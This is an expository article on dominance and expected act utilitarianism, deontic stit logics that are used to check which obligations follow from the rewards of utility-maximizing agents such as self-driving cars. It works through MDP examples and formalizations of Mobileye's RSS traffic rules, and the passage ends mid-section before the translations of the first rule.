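# Checking the obligations of utility-maximizing agents with dominance act utilitarianism and its probabilistic successor

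## Obligations, agency and decision processes

Dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) is a deontic logic, a formal language for reasoning about what agents ought to do. The philosopher John Horty set it out in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). In DAU, an agent ought to ensure whatever all of its best actions guarantee. Expected act utilitarianism (EAU) is a later version for agents whose actions lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. In EAU, the best actions are those with the highest expected value. Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas, computer scientists at Oregon State University, devised EAU and wrote algorithms for both logics that check whether the model of a machine has a given obligation.

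A utility-maximizing agent, such as a self-driving car's controller or an agent that learns from numerical rewards (reinforcement learning), takes the actions that score best on a scale that somebody designed. Such scales are hard to interpret. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) gives the example of a nurse robot whose rewards commit it to helping a patient, as its designer may expect, but also to speeding off to the next one, which the designer may not expect. Stating these commitments as obligations lets a person inspect them. The word "utilitarianism" in the names of both logics refers only to the scoring of outcomes, and neither logic presupposes an ethical theory.

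### Four statements about a car

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, begin with four sentences that are easy to run together:

- The car *will* change lanes. This may come true without any doing of the car's own, for instance because it hits a slippery patch.
- The car *can* change lanes. It has the ability, and may never use it.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. The car itself ensures the change.
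- The car *ought to* change lanes. It may fail to.

No two of these are equivalent, although one may imply another. For example, a car that sees to it that it changes lanes does change lanes. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) contains an earlier version of the list, with a slightly different explanation of "can" as an ability that might leave the car no choice. The 2021 wording fits the logic better, because ability in the logic means that some available action guarantees the result.

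### Why necessity cannot stand for obligation

Engineers who verify cars and robots mostly write requirements in a temporal logic such as linear temporal logic (LTL). These logics express necessity and possibility. The formula □p means that p holds in every accessible world, and in LTL those worlds are the moments of a single timeline from now on. Engineers who use such a logic will want to write "the car ought to stop at the sign" as □stop.

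The obstacle to reading the box as "it is obligatory that" is the principle □p → p (what is necessary is true), which would then mean that agents do whatever they ought to do. The survey *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) illustrates the problem with a stop sign. A car with failed brakes runs the sign and violates the norm. But if "the car stops" held in every accessible world, there would be no world in which a car could run the sign.

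The next consequence is worse for a designer, because much of the interest in obligations lies in what a machine should do after it has broken one. Suppose that the car has run the stop sign, and that the rule for this case is to brake as soon as it safely can. The premises are then □stop and ¬stop. The box principle yields "stop" from □stop, which contradicts ¬stop. Since a contradiction implies every sentence, it follows both that the car should brake and that it should accelerate.

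Deontic logic gives up the principle. Georg von Wright put the subject on a symbolic footing in 1951, and in the standard system that grew out of his work "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world, where an ideal world is one in which all obligations hold good. The actual world need not be ideal. (The survey classes this system as S5, which looks like a slip, since S5 contains □p → p. Logicians usually class it as KD, which has only the weaker principle that the obligatory is also permitted.)

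The standard system has persistent paradoxes, and it also does not represent who is acting. For example, the statement that a lane change ought to happen does not specify which car ought to make it. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argued that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case about the agent's actions, and he introduced a separate operator for the former. He based it on Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory of action, the source of stit logic, where "stit" is short for "sees to it that".

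### Moments, histories and actions

Stit logic models time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree, with a single past and possibly several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. Sentences are true or false at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that runs through it. The pair is necessary because "the car will change lanes" can be true at m on one history and false at m on another.

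An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made a given choice. The actions available at m divide the histories through m into groups that do not overlap. By acting, the agent narrows the future to one group, and chance and other agents determine which history in the group comes about. Actions must meet two conditions. First, if two histories share a moment after m, they belong to the same action at m, because an agent cannot choose at m between histories that divide only later. Second, when several agents act at once, any choice open to one must be compatible with any choice open to the others. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) and other works call this second condition "independence of agents".

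Two agency operators rest on this picture. For an agent α and a statement A, let |A|ₘ be the set of histories through m on which A holds, let Hₘ be the set of all histories through m, and let Choiceₘ(h) be the action that contains h. Then:

- [α cstit: A] holds at m/h if and only if Choiceₘ(h) ⊆ |A|ₘ. The chosen action guarantees A. The "c" honours the logician Brian Chellas.
- [α dstit: A] holds at m/h if and only if Choiceₘ(h) ⊆ |A|ₘ and |A|ₘ ≠ Hₘ. The chosen action guarantees A, and A could have failed. The "d" stands for "deliberative".

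A small tree with four histories shows the difference. At moment m, a car is driving in the right-hand lane. It can steer left, which leaves h1 and h2 open, or steer straight, which leaves h3 and h4 open. On h1 the car changes lanes at once. On h2 a van delays it, and it changes lanes shortly afterwards. On h3 it skids into the left lane on a wet patch. On h4 it stays in the right-hand lane. Let A be "the car changes lanes", and let B be "the traffic light ahead turns red", which happens on all four histories.

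| History | Action at m | A | cstit: A | dstit: A | B | cstit: B | dstit: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | steer left | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| h2 | steer left | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| h3 | hold lane | true | false | false | true | true | false |
| h4 | hold lane | false | false | false | true | true | false |

The skid on h3 shows the difference between "will" and "sees to it". The car ends up in the other lane, but holding the lane did not guarantee this, since h4 was also possible. The traffic light shows the difference between cstit and dstit. Under cstit, the car "sees to it" that the light turns red, because the light would turn red whatever the car did. Under dstit it does not, because dstit excludes outcomes that were inevitable.

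At m/h4 the car does not change lanes, but it can, because one of its available actions guarantees A (written ∃[α cstit: A] in the 2021 paper). Whether it ought to change lanes depends on which of its two actions is best, and comparing them requires assigning values to the histories. If steering left is the only best action, the car ought to change lanes at all four pairs, including m/h4, where it does not. The tree can therefore represent a violated obligation, which □p → p rules out.

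The obligation operator applies to a cstit formula, written ⊙[α cstit: A] in DAU and ⊗[α cstit: A] in EAU. Both are read as "α ought to see to it that A". Plain-text copies of these papers often omit the box and diamond signs, which can reverse a point. For example, the EAU principle that ought implies can needs a diamond, for possibility, before its second [α cstit: A]. Without the diamond, the formula means that agents do whatever they ought to do.

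### Temporal formulas and model checking

A is usually a formula about how events unfold. DAU takes these formulas from CTL*, a temporal logic for branching time. Along one history, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and X means "at the next moment". Before such a formula, ∀ means "on every history from the current moment" and ∃ means "on some history from the current moment". The box therefore no longer expresses necessity across histories, which CTL* expresses with ∀.

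The 2020 paper contains the example ∃X(p) ∧ ∀◇□(p). If p stands for "the car is in the left lane", the formula means that in some future the car is in the left lane at the next moment, and in every future the car is eventually in the left lane for good.

In model checking, an engineer supplies a mathematical model of a system and a formula, and an algorithm determines whether the model satisfies the formula. The check covers every behaviour that the model allows, whereas a simulation or a road test samples only some behaviours. It does not establish whether the model resembles the real car.

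### Decision processes

A bare tree shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Machine learning usually models action under uncertainty with a Markov decision process (MDP), which includes these probabilities. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for entering state s. Labels on the states, such as "crashed", connect the MDP to the logic. A policy specifies an action for every state or, if it is stochastic, a probability for each action. Once a policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

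In an invented example, a car is stuck behind a lorry. In the state *behind*, it earns a reward of 1 per step and can stay or overtake. Overtaking leads to *clear* with probability 0.97 and to *crashed* with probability 0.03. The car then earns 2 per step for ever in *clear*, or 0 for ever in *crashed*.

Agents of this kind maximize discounted value, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. For a policy π and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

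V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where E is the average over all runs that start in s₀ = s and follow π. The value of a single action assumes that the agent takes it once and then follows π:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′), summed over all next states s′.

With γ = 0.9, the state *clear* is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and *crashed* is worth 0. Staying behind the lorry forever is worth 10. Overtaking at once has Q = 1 + 0.9 × 0.97 × 20 = 18.46, while waiting one step and then overtaking gives 1 + 0.9 × 18.46 = 17.61, so the optimal policy is to overtake at once. The 2022 paper defines Q without the current reward R(s) or the outer factor γ. This changes the numbers but not the ranking of actions in any one state, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards.

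A Markov decision process (MDP) unrolls into a stit tree. Each visit to a state becomes a new moment, each possible run becomes a history, and the discounted sum of the run's rewards becomes the history's value. An action such as "overtake" is a single action in the MDP but a different set of histories at each moment of the tree. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) therefore suggest labelling each of these sets with the MDP's name for the action, which they call its "type".

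EAU expresses the content of obligations in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) instead of CTL*. PCTL can put bounds on the probability of an event. For example, P≥0.95 [¬crashed U clear], where U means "until", says that with probability at least 0.95 the car reaches the clear lane without crashing first. To check this for a fixed policy, the algorithm assigns probability 1 to states where success is certain and 0 to states where it is impossible, then solves a system of linear equations for the rest. Under the overtaking policy, the result for *behind* is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97, so the formula holds. Under the policy of staying, the equation for *behind* becomes x = x, which any number solves, so the algorithm must first identify that the clear lane is out of reach and set the probability to 0.

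When no policy is fixed, the event has no single probability, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require a PCTL bound to hold under every possible policy. An upper bound must therefore hold under the policy that makes the event most likely, and a lower bound under the policy that makes it least likely. In the lorry example, P≤0.01 [◇crashed] is false of the MDP because a car that overtakes crashes with probability 0.03. P>0.01 [◇crashed] is also false, because a car that stays put never crashes. So when the policy is left open, putting "not" in front of a P formula is not equivalent to asserting the opposite bound.

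### Having an obligation and meeting it

In DAU and EAU, an agent's obligations come from its own utility rather than from an outside source such as a law or an employer, so the phrase "has an obligation" has a technical sense. For MDPs, Makarova and Abbas say that an agent has an obligation if following the optimal policy yields a Markov chain that satisfies the obligation's content, which is the state of affairs the agent is to ensure. An agent can have an obligation in this sense without fulfilling it.

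The car behind the lorry has an obligation with the content P≥0.95 [◇clear], since its optimal policy reaches the clear lane with probability 0.97. It has no obligation with the content P≤0.01 [◇crashed], since the same policy crashes three times in a hundred. That second verdict is a finding about the rewards, and a designer who dislikes it has to change them. If *crashed* costs 100 per step instead of 0, the Q of overtaking falls to −8.54, staying behind the lorry becomes optimal, and a car that follows this policy for good never crashes. The car now has the obligation that it lacked. (An obligation that depends only on the best next action, with later choices left open, can come out differently.)

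Whether an agent meets an obligation depends on what it actually does. With the original rewards, a timid car that stays behind the lorry for ever is obliged to reach the clear lane but never does. It also keeps its crash risk under one per cent, although it is not obliged to. Checking only the optimal policy would not show how this car behaves.

Makarova and Abbas equate meeting an obligation with acting optimally, which is stricter than a designer usually needs. In a wider sense, an agent meets an obligation if its actual behaviour satisfies the obligation's content. A car that tosses a coin at every step and overtakes on heads has a value of 17.69, short of the optimal 18.46, but it too reaches the clear lane with probability 0.97. It therefore meets its obligation in the wider sense while acting suboptimally. The wider sense is better for checking real controllers, since a trained agent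 is seldom exactly optimal.

### The line of work

Horty's 2001 book develops DAU without expected values. Reviewing the book, Bartha (2002) described deontic logic as being in "moderate crisis" over its paradoxes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied DAU to autonomous vehicles in a 2020 conference paper, which analysed a set of Intel's safety rules and sketched a model checker. Their 2021 journal paper added an implementation, conditional obligations in the checker, and an account of how obligations carry over in time. EAU followed in 2022, together with a method for finding the obligations of an existing agent. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned to whole policies and to changing a policy that conflicts with an obligation. Makarova and Abbas (2025) continued this work directly with an algorithm that looks for the most rewarding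 policy among those that satisfy a PCTL constraint, though it guarantees only a local optimum. Two 2026 papers address related topics but don't continue this work. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* studies the principle that ought implies can in a stit language without time, and *From Actions to Obligations* joins deontic logic to a logic of how actions change what agents know.

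## Which actions count as best

Whether the car in the lane-change tree ought to change lanes depends on how the logic ranks its two actions. Most actions allow several histories, some better than others, so the values of individual histories are not enough to rank the actions. The main difference between DAU and EAU is the rule each uses to rank actions.

### The gambling problem

Under the simplest rule, something ought to be the case if it holds on every best history through the moment, and an agent ought to do something if it ought to be the case that the agent does it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, a set of course notes on deontic stit logic, applies this rule to a competitor called Albert. Performing at his best leads to an outcome worth 8 if he wins the medal and 5 if he does not, while settling for less leads to an outcome worth 2. Albert wins on the best history, so it ought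 to be the case that he wins, but the rule does not oblige him to see to it that he wins because he cannot guarantee a win. The rule obliges him to perform at his best, which seems right.

Horty's gambling problem shows where the simple rule fails. An agent has five dollars and can either keep them or gamble them for ten dollars or nothing, at unspecified odds. In the best history the agent gambles and wins, so under the rule the agent ought to gamble. Yet nothing in the problem favours gambling over keeping the money. The same rule would oblige a car to speed whenever its best possible outcome was a fast trip without a crash, however likely a crash was.

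Horty therefore ranked actions by dominance, an ordering he adapted from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where the chooser has no probabilities to work with.

### Dominance

The definition has five steps.

1. Every history h has a number Value(h). All agents share this number, so DAU has no separate payoffs for separate agents.
2. A set of histories Y is at least as good as a set Z, written Z ≤ Y, if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in Z and every h′ in Y. The worst history in Y must be at least as good as the best in Z.
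3. Let S be one combination of choices by all the other agents. An action K′ is at least as good as K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every such S. K′ dominates K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′.
4. The best actions, Optimal, are those that no other available action dominates.
5. ⊙[α cstit: A] holds at m/h if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every K in Optimal. In words, α ought to see to it that A if every undominated action guarantees A.

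Step 3 is called sure-thing reasoning: if an action is better whatever the others do, the agent need not know what they will do. For example, suppose that a car is about to merge in front of a van. The car can signal or not, and the van can brake or hold its speed. The four outcomes have these values:

| | Van brakes | Van holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car signals | 9 | 4 |
| Car does not signal | 8 | 3 |

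Signalling yields 9 or 4, and not signalling yields 8 or 3. The two sets are not ordered as wholes, because the 4 from signalling is worse than the 8 from not signalling. But signalling is better in each column (9 versus 8, and 4 versus 3), so it dominates and the car ought to signal.

This result depends on counting the van as an agent. If the modeller treats the van as part of the environment, there are no columns, only the two unordered sets, and the obligation disappears. Makarova and Abbas use the kind of model used in reinforcement learning, which treats all other agents as part of the chance and nondeterminism in a single agent's environment.

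Sure-thing reasoning also assumes that the car's choice does not influence the van's. Suppose van drivers tend to close the gap when they see a signal, so they brake 50% of the time after a signal and 90% of the time without one. Signalling is then worth 6.5 on average and not signalling is worth 7.5, even though signalling is still better in each column. Stit theory excludes such influence between simultaneous choices, so a modeller who expects it has to place the van's choice at a later moment.

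Dominance often leaves more than one best action. In a 2021 example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent has three actions at one moment. The first leads to a history worth 3, the second to a history worth 8, and the third to histories worth 7 and 9. The second and third actions both dominate the first, but neither dominates the other, since 8 lies between 7 and 9. Both therefore count as best, and the agent is obliged to ensure only what both guarantee. The 2021 paper concludes that the agent has no obligations at that moment, which is true apart from trivial ones, such as ensuring a tautology.

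### Expected value

EAU keeps step 5 and replaces the ranking. Each next moment m′ that an action can lead to has a probability Pr(m′ | m), and the probability Pr(h | m) of a history is the product of these probabilities along it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas defined the quality Q(K) of an action in 2022 with two formulas. The first is

Q(K) = Σ Value(h) · Pr(h | m), summed over the histories h in K.

It applies if the agent has no real choice after m, or if its later choices make no difference to the utility available. At every other moment, the formula is recursive:

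Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′), summed over the next moments m′, where K′ ranges over the actions available at m′.

Taking the maximum assumes that the agent will choose well later. The best actions, called E-Optimal, are those with the highest Q, and ⊗[α cstit: A] holds if every one of them guarantees A.

The 2022 paper works through a tree with five histories. At moment m, the agent can take K₁, which leads for certain to a second moment m′, or K₂, which leads to h4 (worth 10) or h5 (worth 5) with equal probability. At m′ it can take K₃, which leads to h1 (worth 7), or K₄, which leads to h2 (worth 8) with probability 0.7 and h3 (worth 4) with probability 0.3. (The original caption gives the last two actions the wrong numbers, and the 2024 reprint corrects them.) The calculation runs backwards:

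- Q(K₃) = 7 and Q(K₄) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8.
- Q(K₁) = 1 × max(7, 6.8) = 7.
- Q(K₂) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

K₂ is the only best action at m. A statement B holds on both of its histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. At m′ the best action is K₃, which does not guarantee B, so the agent has no such obligation there. Under dominance, the agent would have no obligation to ensure B at either moment, because neither set dominates the other at m ({7, 8, 4} and {10, 5}) or at m′ ({7} and {8, 4}).

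The definition of ⊗ ranks actions as if the agent will choose well later, but the guarantee in step 5 must cover every history in the action, including those that only a bad later choice would bring about. If h1 were worth 10 instead of 7, K₁ would be the best action, because the agent could later choose K₃ and reach h1, the only history where a statement A holds. The agent would still have no one-step obligation at m to ensure A, because K₁ also allows h2 and h3. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced strategic obligations in 2024 to deal with such cases.

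### Why the best action is Bellman-optimal

In an MDP, an action is Bellman-optimal if it has the highest expected discounted reward, given optimal behaviour afterwards. EAU selects the same actions when Value(h) is the discounted sum of the rewards along h. This equivalence is not obvious from the formulas because the recursion for Q(K) contains neither a reward nor a discount factor.

The argument starts from a moment m that the agent reaches at time t. All histories through m have the same past, so their values share a fixed part C, the discounted rewards up to and including time t. The rest of each value is discounted by at least t + 1 steps. So for an action a taken in the current state s and followed by optimal behaviour,

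Q(K) = C + γ^(t+1) · q(s, a), where

q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [ R(s′) + γ · max q(s′, a′) ], summed over all next states s′.

The equation for q is the Bellman equation. Every action available at m has the same C and the same positive factor γ^(t+1), so Q(K) and q(s, a) rank the actions in the same order. The 2022 paper describes the two qualities as the same, but strictly only the rankings they give are the same.

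The example of the car behind the lorry shows the difference. At the start, overtaking at once is worth 18.46 and waiting one step first is worth 17.61. If the car waits a step and faces the same choice again, the two values are unchanged in the MDP because the state is the same. In the tree, where values count from the beginning of the history, they become 17.61 and 16.85. The gap shrinks to 0.9 times its original size, from 0.85 to 0.76, but overtaking is still better.

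The ranking depends only on the current state, so an agent has the same best actions every time it returns to a given state. A checker can therefore find them in the finite MDP without building the infinite tree. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use value iteration, a standard algorithm that applies Bellman's equation repeatedly until the values converge.

### Histories with probability zero

As written, the first formula for Q(K) can fail to distinguish between actions. Suppose a car has a 0.1 chance of skidding at every step, forever. The history on which it never skids has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 …, which is zero. Every other history also has probability zero, so Value(h) · Pr(h | m) is always zero and the formula ranks no action above another.

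The formula works if chance plays no further part after some point. For instance, once the car overtakes the lorry, only two histories remain, worth 19 with probability 0.97 and 1 with probability 0.03, and the formula correctly gives 18.46. The recursion is also insufficient by itself. The 2024 paper gives it without the first formula, and in that form it does not include Value, so a Q of 5 for every action at every moment would satisfy it.

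Makarova and Abbas partly fix this flaw by assigning probabilities to sets of histories that share a finite beginning, which is the usual way to handle infinite runs, but their appendix still adds up products for single histories. Reading Q(K) as an expectation, the average of Value(h) over the runs that begin with K and continue optimally, fixes the flaw fully. For discounted rewards, this average satisfies Bellman's equation. The model checker computes Bellman values directly, so the flaw does not affect it.

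### One junction under both rules

A car comes to a junction with a poor view of the side road. It can cross slowly, which is worth 8 for certain, or fast, which is worth 10 with probability 0.95 but ends in a crash with probability 0.05. Suppose first that a crash is worth −20.

Under dominance, the car compares {8} with {10, −20}. Neither action dominates the other, so both are best. Because only one of them, crossing slowly, guarantees that there is no crash, the car has no obligation to avoid a crash.

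Under expected value, crossing fast is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, which is more than 8, so the car ought to cross fast. These rewards also oblige it to ensure P≥0.05 [◇crash], a crash risk of at least five per cent, though no designer would write that down as a requirement.

The picture changes with the value of a crash:

| Value of a crash | Expected value of fast | Best under dominance | Best under expected value | Ought to avoid the crash? |
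|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 8.5 | both | fast | under neither rule |
| −30 | 8.0 | both | both | under neither rule |
| −40 | 7.5 | both | slow | under expected value only |

Dominance would give the same answer if a crash were worth −1,000,000 or had a probability of one in a billion. It uses only the order of the values, so replacing −20, 8 and 10 with 1, 2 and 3 changes nothing. This helps a designer who can rank outcomes but has no basis for assigning them numbers. However, dominance yields few obligations in uncertain surroundings, because a single bad history is often enough to stop one action from dominating another. An obligation to drive carefully, for example, is hard to derive, because any chance of a better outcome from driving recklessly, however small, stops careful driving from dominating it.

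Expected value depends on the sizes of the values and yields more obligations than dominance. When the agent makes only one choice and every history has a positive probability, a dominated action always has a lower expected value than the action that dominates it, so every DAU obligation is also an EAU obligation. This can fail when the agent has later choices. Suppose a ring road is worth 5, while the main road leads to a fork where the car can choose between 5 and 3. The ring road dominates because DAU treats the car's own later mistake like any other bad outcome. Under EAU the two roads tie at 5 because the car will choose well at the fork, so the car has no obligation to take the ring road.

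Small changes in the rewards or probabilities can change the extra obligations. The car ought to cross fast if the reward for a crash is −29, but slowly if it is −31. With the reward at −20, the best action changes once the crash probability passes one in fifteen. Designers seldom have a reason to prefer −20 to −40 as the number for "very bad". A single result from an EAU check is therefore less informative than the threshold at which the result changes, which is −30 in the first example. A designer can find the threshold by repeating the check with different rewards. Rounding errors near a threshold can also hide a tie, and an implementation that keeps only one of two tied actions will report obligations that do not hold in the model.

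### Principles that both oughts obey

Both oughts have the form "every best action guarantees A", so they obey the same basic laws however the actions are ranked. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove most of these laws for EAU. In the table, "ought A" is short for the full formula for an agent α.

| Principle | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ought implies can | If ought A, some available action guarantees A | At least one best action exists, and it guarantees A |
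| Logical consequence | If A implies B, then ought A implies ought B | Every history that satisfies A satisfies B |
| Conjunction | Ought A and ought B together are equivalent to ought (A and B) | An action guarantees both exactly if it guarantees each |
| Tautologies | Ought A, for every tautology A | Every action guarantees a tautology |
| No conflict | Never ought A and ought not-A | No action guarantees both |
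| No conflict between agents | Never α ought A and β ought not-A | Any action of α shares a history with any action of β |

The first principle requires a best action to exist. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite Horty's theorem that DAU always has one if the agent has finitely many actions. With infinitely many, there may be none. For example, if a car may choose any speed below 50 km/h and faster is always better, no speed is best because a faster one is always available. Every statement, even a contradiction, would then be obligatory, because there would be no best action that fails to guarantee it. A modeller must therefore divide such a range into finitely many steps.

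The law of conjunction is easy to misapply to probabilities. Suppose a car ought to avoid cyclists with probability at least 0.9 and ought to avoid pedestrians with probability at least 0.9. It follows that the car ought to meet both bounds, but not that it ought to avoid both groups with probability at least 0.9. The two kinds of failure may occur on different runs, so the joint probability can be as low as 0.8. Similarly, obligations to make heads at least 0.5 likely and tails at least 0.5 likely do not conflict, since a fair coin meets both.

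The most contestable of these laws is that obligations never conflict. People do seem to face dilemmas in which each of two incompatible acts is required. If two such acts are equally good and better than all others, DAU obliges the agent to do one or the other, but neither in particular. In his survey, Shea-Blymyer counts this as a weakness. He adds a related one, that DAU cannot express an obligation that nobody can fulfil. Whatever is inevitable is obligatory in DAU, so a car that cannot avoid a collision has no duty to avoid it, and in the cstit sense it even ought to see to it that it collides.

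His survey discusses several ways to deal with the conflict, all of which have drawbacks. Defeasible logic would let a stronger consideration cancel an obligation, but critics reply that one could then no longer tell a violated norm from a suspended one. Giving one obligation more weight than another adds little, because DAU already ranks outcomes. Paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, would tolerate the conflict but require giving up other principles that most logicians accept.

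Linguists and philosophers of language disagree about whether the conjunction law holds for the English word "ought". Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends the law for the "ought" of obligation when the two contents are consistent, but rejects it for the "ought" of expectation, as in "the train ought to be here by now". The consistency condition allows for dilemmas, in which obligations conflict. It would make no difference in DAU and EAU, where an agent's obligations are always consistent with one another.

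### Ross's paradox

The law of logical consequence leads to a puzzle that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, because mailing it implies mailing it or burning it. The conclusion sounds wrong, since someone who burns the letter seems to have done part of what was required. DAU and EAU both validate the inference, because if every best action guarantees that the agent mails the letter, it also guarantees that the agent mails or burns it.

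A common reply is that the conclusion, that you ought to mail the letter or burn it, is true but misleading. Someone who knows that you ought to mail the letter has no reason to make this weaker claim, and making it suggests that you may do either. Burning the letter satisfies the weaker obligation but violates the stronger one, which still applies.

DAU can make part of this reply precise, because it distinguishes the obligation to mail or burn from a permission to burn. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary: α may see to it that A if it is not the case that α ought to see to it that not-A. Since every best action guarantees that the letter does not burn, the agent ought not to burn it and has no permission to do so. (The paper explains a permission as an ability to ensure A without violating an obligation. The formula is weaker. If the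 only best action is to toss a coin, the agent has permission for heads but cannot ensure it.)

Other logicians give up the law of consequence, but that makes more work for a system designer. A car that ought to keep its collision risk below 0.01 should also count as obliged to keep it below 0.05, and without the law the designer would have to check each bound separately. Adding the condition from dstit that the content could have failed is not enough either. It removes obligations to ensure tautologies, but it doesn't rule out "mail or burn", which could also fail, for instance if the letter stays in a drawer.

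Because of Ross's paradox, a verification report can state an obligation that is correct but weak. "The car ought to keep its collision risk below one half" may be true only because the car ought to keep it below one per cent. A reader who sees only the weaker obligation may mistake it for the standard that the car's rewards set, though another car that crashes on four runs in ten would meet it. The verifier can prevent this mistake by tightening the bound until the check fails and reporting the strongest obligation that holds.

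### What the agent knows

The probabilities in EAU belong to the engineer's model and need not match what the agent believes. Several logics instead start from the agent's beliefs or knowledge. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, uses subjective probabilities for what an agent expects other agents to do at the same moment. An attempt to bring about A is then the choice that maximizes the chance of A. At the junction, crossing slowly is an attempt to avoid a crash, regardless of the utility assigned to a crash. Because this definition doesn't weigh values overall, we can use it to determine what a car is trying to do but not whether it ought to try. Broersen is interested in responsibility and liability, where a failed attempt may matter as much as a result.

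Horty's later work concerns agents who do not know which moment they are at. In one puzzle that came out of this work, an agent can bet that a hidden coin shows heads, or refrain. A correct bet pays ten euros and a wrong bet pays nothing. Refraining always pays ten euros, so it is the sensible choice. Under DAU, however, the agent ought to refrain only if the coin shows tails, because the two actions tie if it shows heads. Since the agent cannot tell which side is showing, it does not know that it ought to refrain.

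Horty's solution relies on action types, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) added to the theory in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. Betting on heads is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, so one can compare types across all the moments that the agent cannot distinguish. Betting yields ten or nothing and refraining always yields ten, so refraining dominates. Refraining also has the higher expected value whenever tails has a positive probability. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) build a logic that resolves Horty's puzzles by separating what is best given the facts from what is best given the agent's knowledge.

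*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) extends this work from knowledge to belief. Its system, which Makarova and Abbas consider the closest relative of EAU, represents beliefs by probability measures and derives oughts from them. In the junction example, with a crash at −40 and a true crash probability of 0.05, the car ought to cross slowly. A car that wrongly puts the probability at 0.001 calculates an expected utility of 9.95 for crossing fast, and relative to its own beliefs it ought to do that. An EAU check on the engineer's model reports only the obligation to cross slowly, even though the car will act on its beliefs and cross fast.

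## Writing traffic rules as obligations

Someone has to write an obligation as a formula before an engineer can check whether a car has that obligation, and traffic rules in plain English rarely have one obvious translation. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published a formalization of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's driver-assistance subsidiary Mobileye. They revised it in 2021, and some of the revisions change what the rules require.

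### The rules and their two levels

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. No car can rule out every accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS therefore aims at cars that never cause an accident. It builds on five common-sense rules:

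1. Do not run into the car ahead of you.
2. When you change lanes, do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something that others give you, not something that you take.
4. Drive with care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a sixth rule that is not on Mobileye's list, which says that a car does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They derived it from a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject over-cautious readings of the duty of care, because cars that followed such readings would block traffic.

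They left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague to formalize. The English wording is vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both rules mathematically. Under rule 4, a car must allow for the possibility that any spot it cannot see hides a vehicle moving at any reasonable speed. Under rule 5, when another car fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation, a car must take evasive action if it can do so while respecting its constraints towards everybody else. A translation into DAU could have started from these definitions.

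The definitions belong to a lower level of RSS. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, separates the five informal principles from exact safety rules, each of which covers a single driving scenario. A safety rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a response that keeps it safe from then on. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

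vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car needs up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. Hasuo quotes the values ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s² from a study of car-following. With these values, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of about 34 metres.

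*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS's car-following model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur. Hasuo can argue only informally that a safe response also respects the five principles, because the principles have no formal definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas work on the principles. Their formulas contain statements such as "collision with the car ahead" but no speeds or distances, because the formulas are meant for the planner that decides whether to change lanes, not the one that steers.

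In DAU, a car's obligations follow from the values of its histories. Writing a traffic rule as a DAU formula therefore does not impose the rule on the car, but it lets an engineer test whether the car's values yield that obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later ran such tests on a highway-driving controller.

### Hitting someone from behind

Let φ stand for "collision with the car ahead". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer two translations of rule 1:

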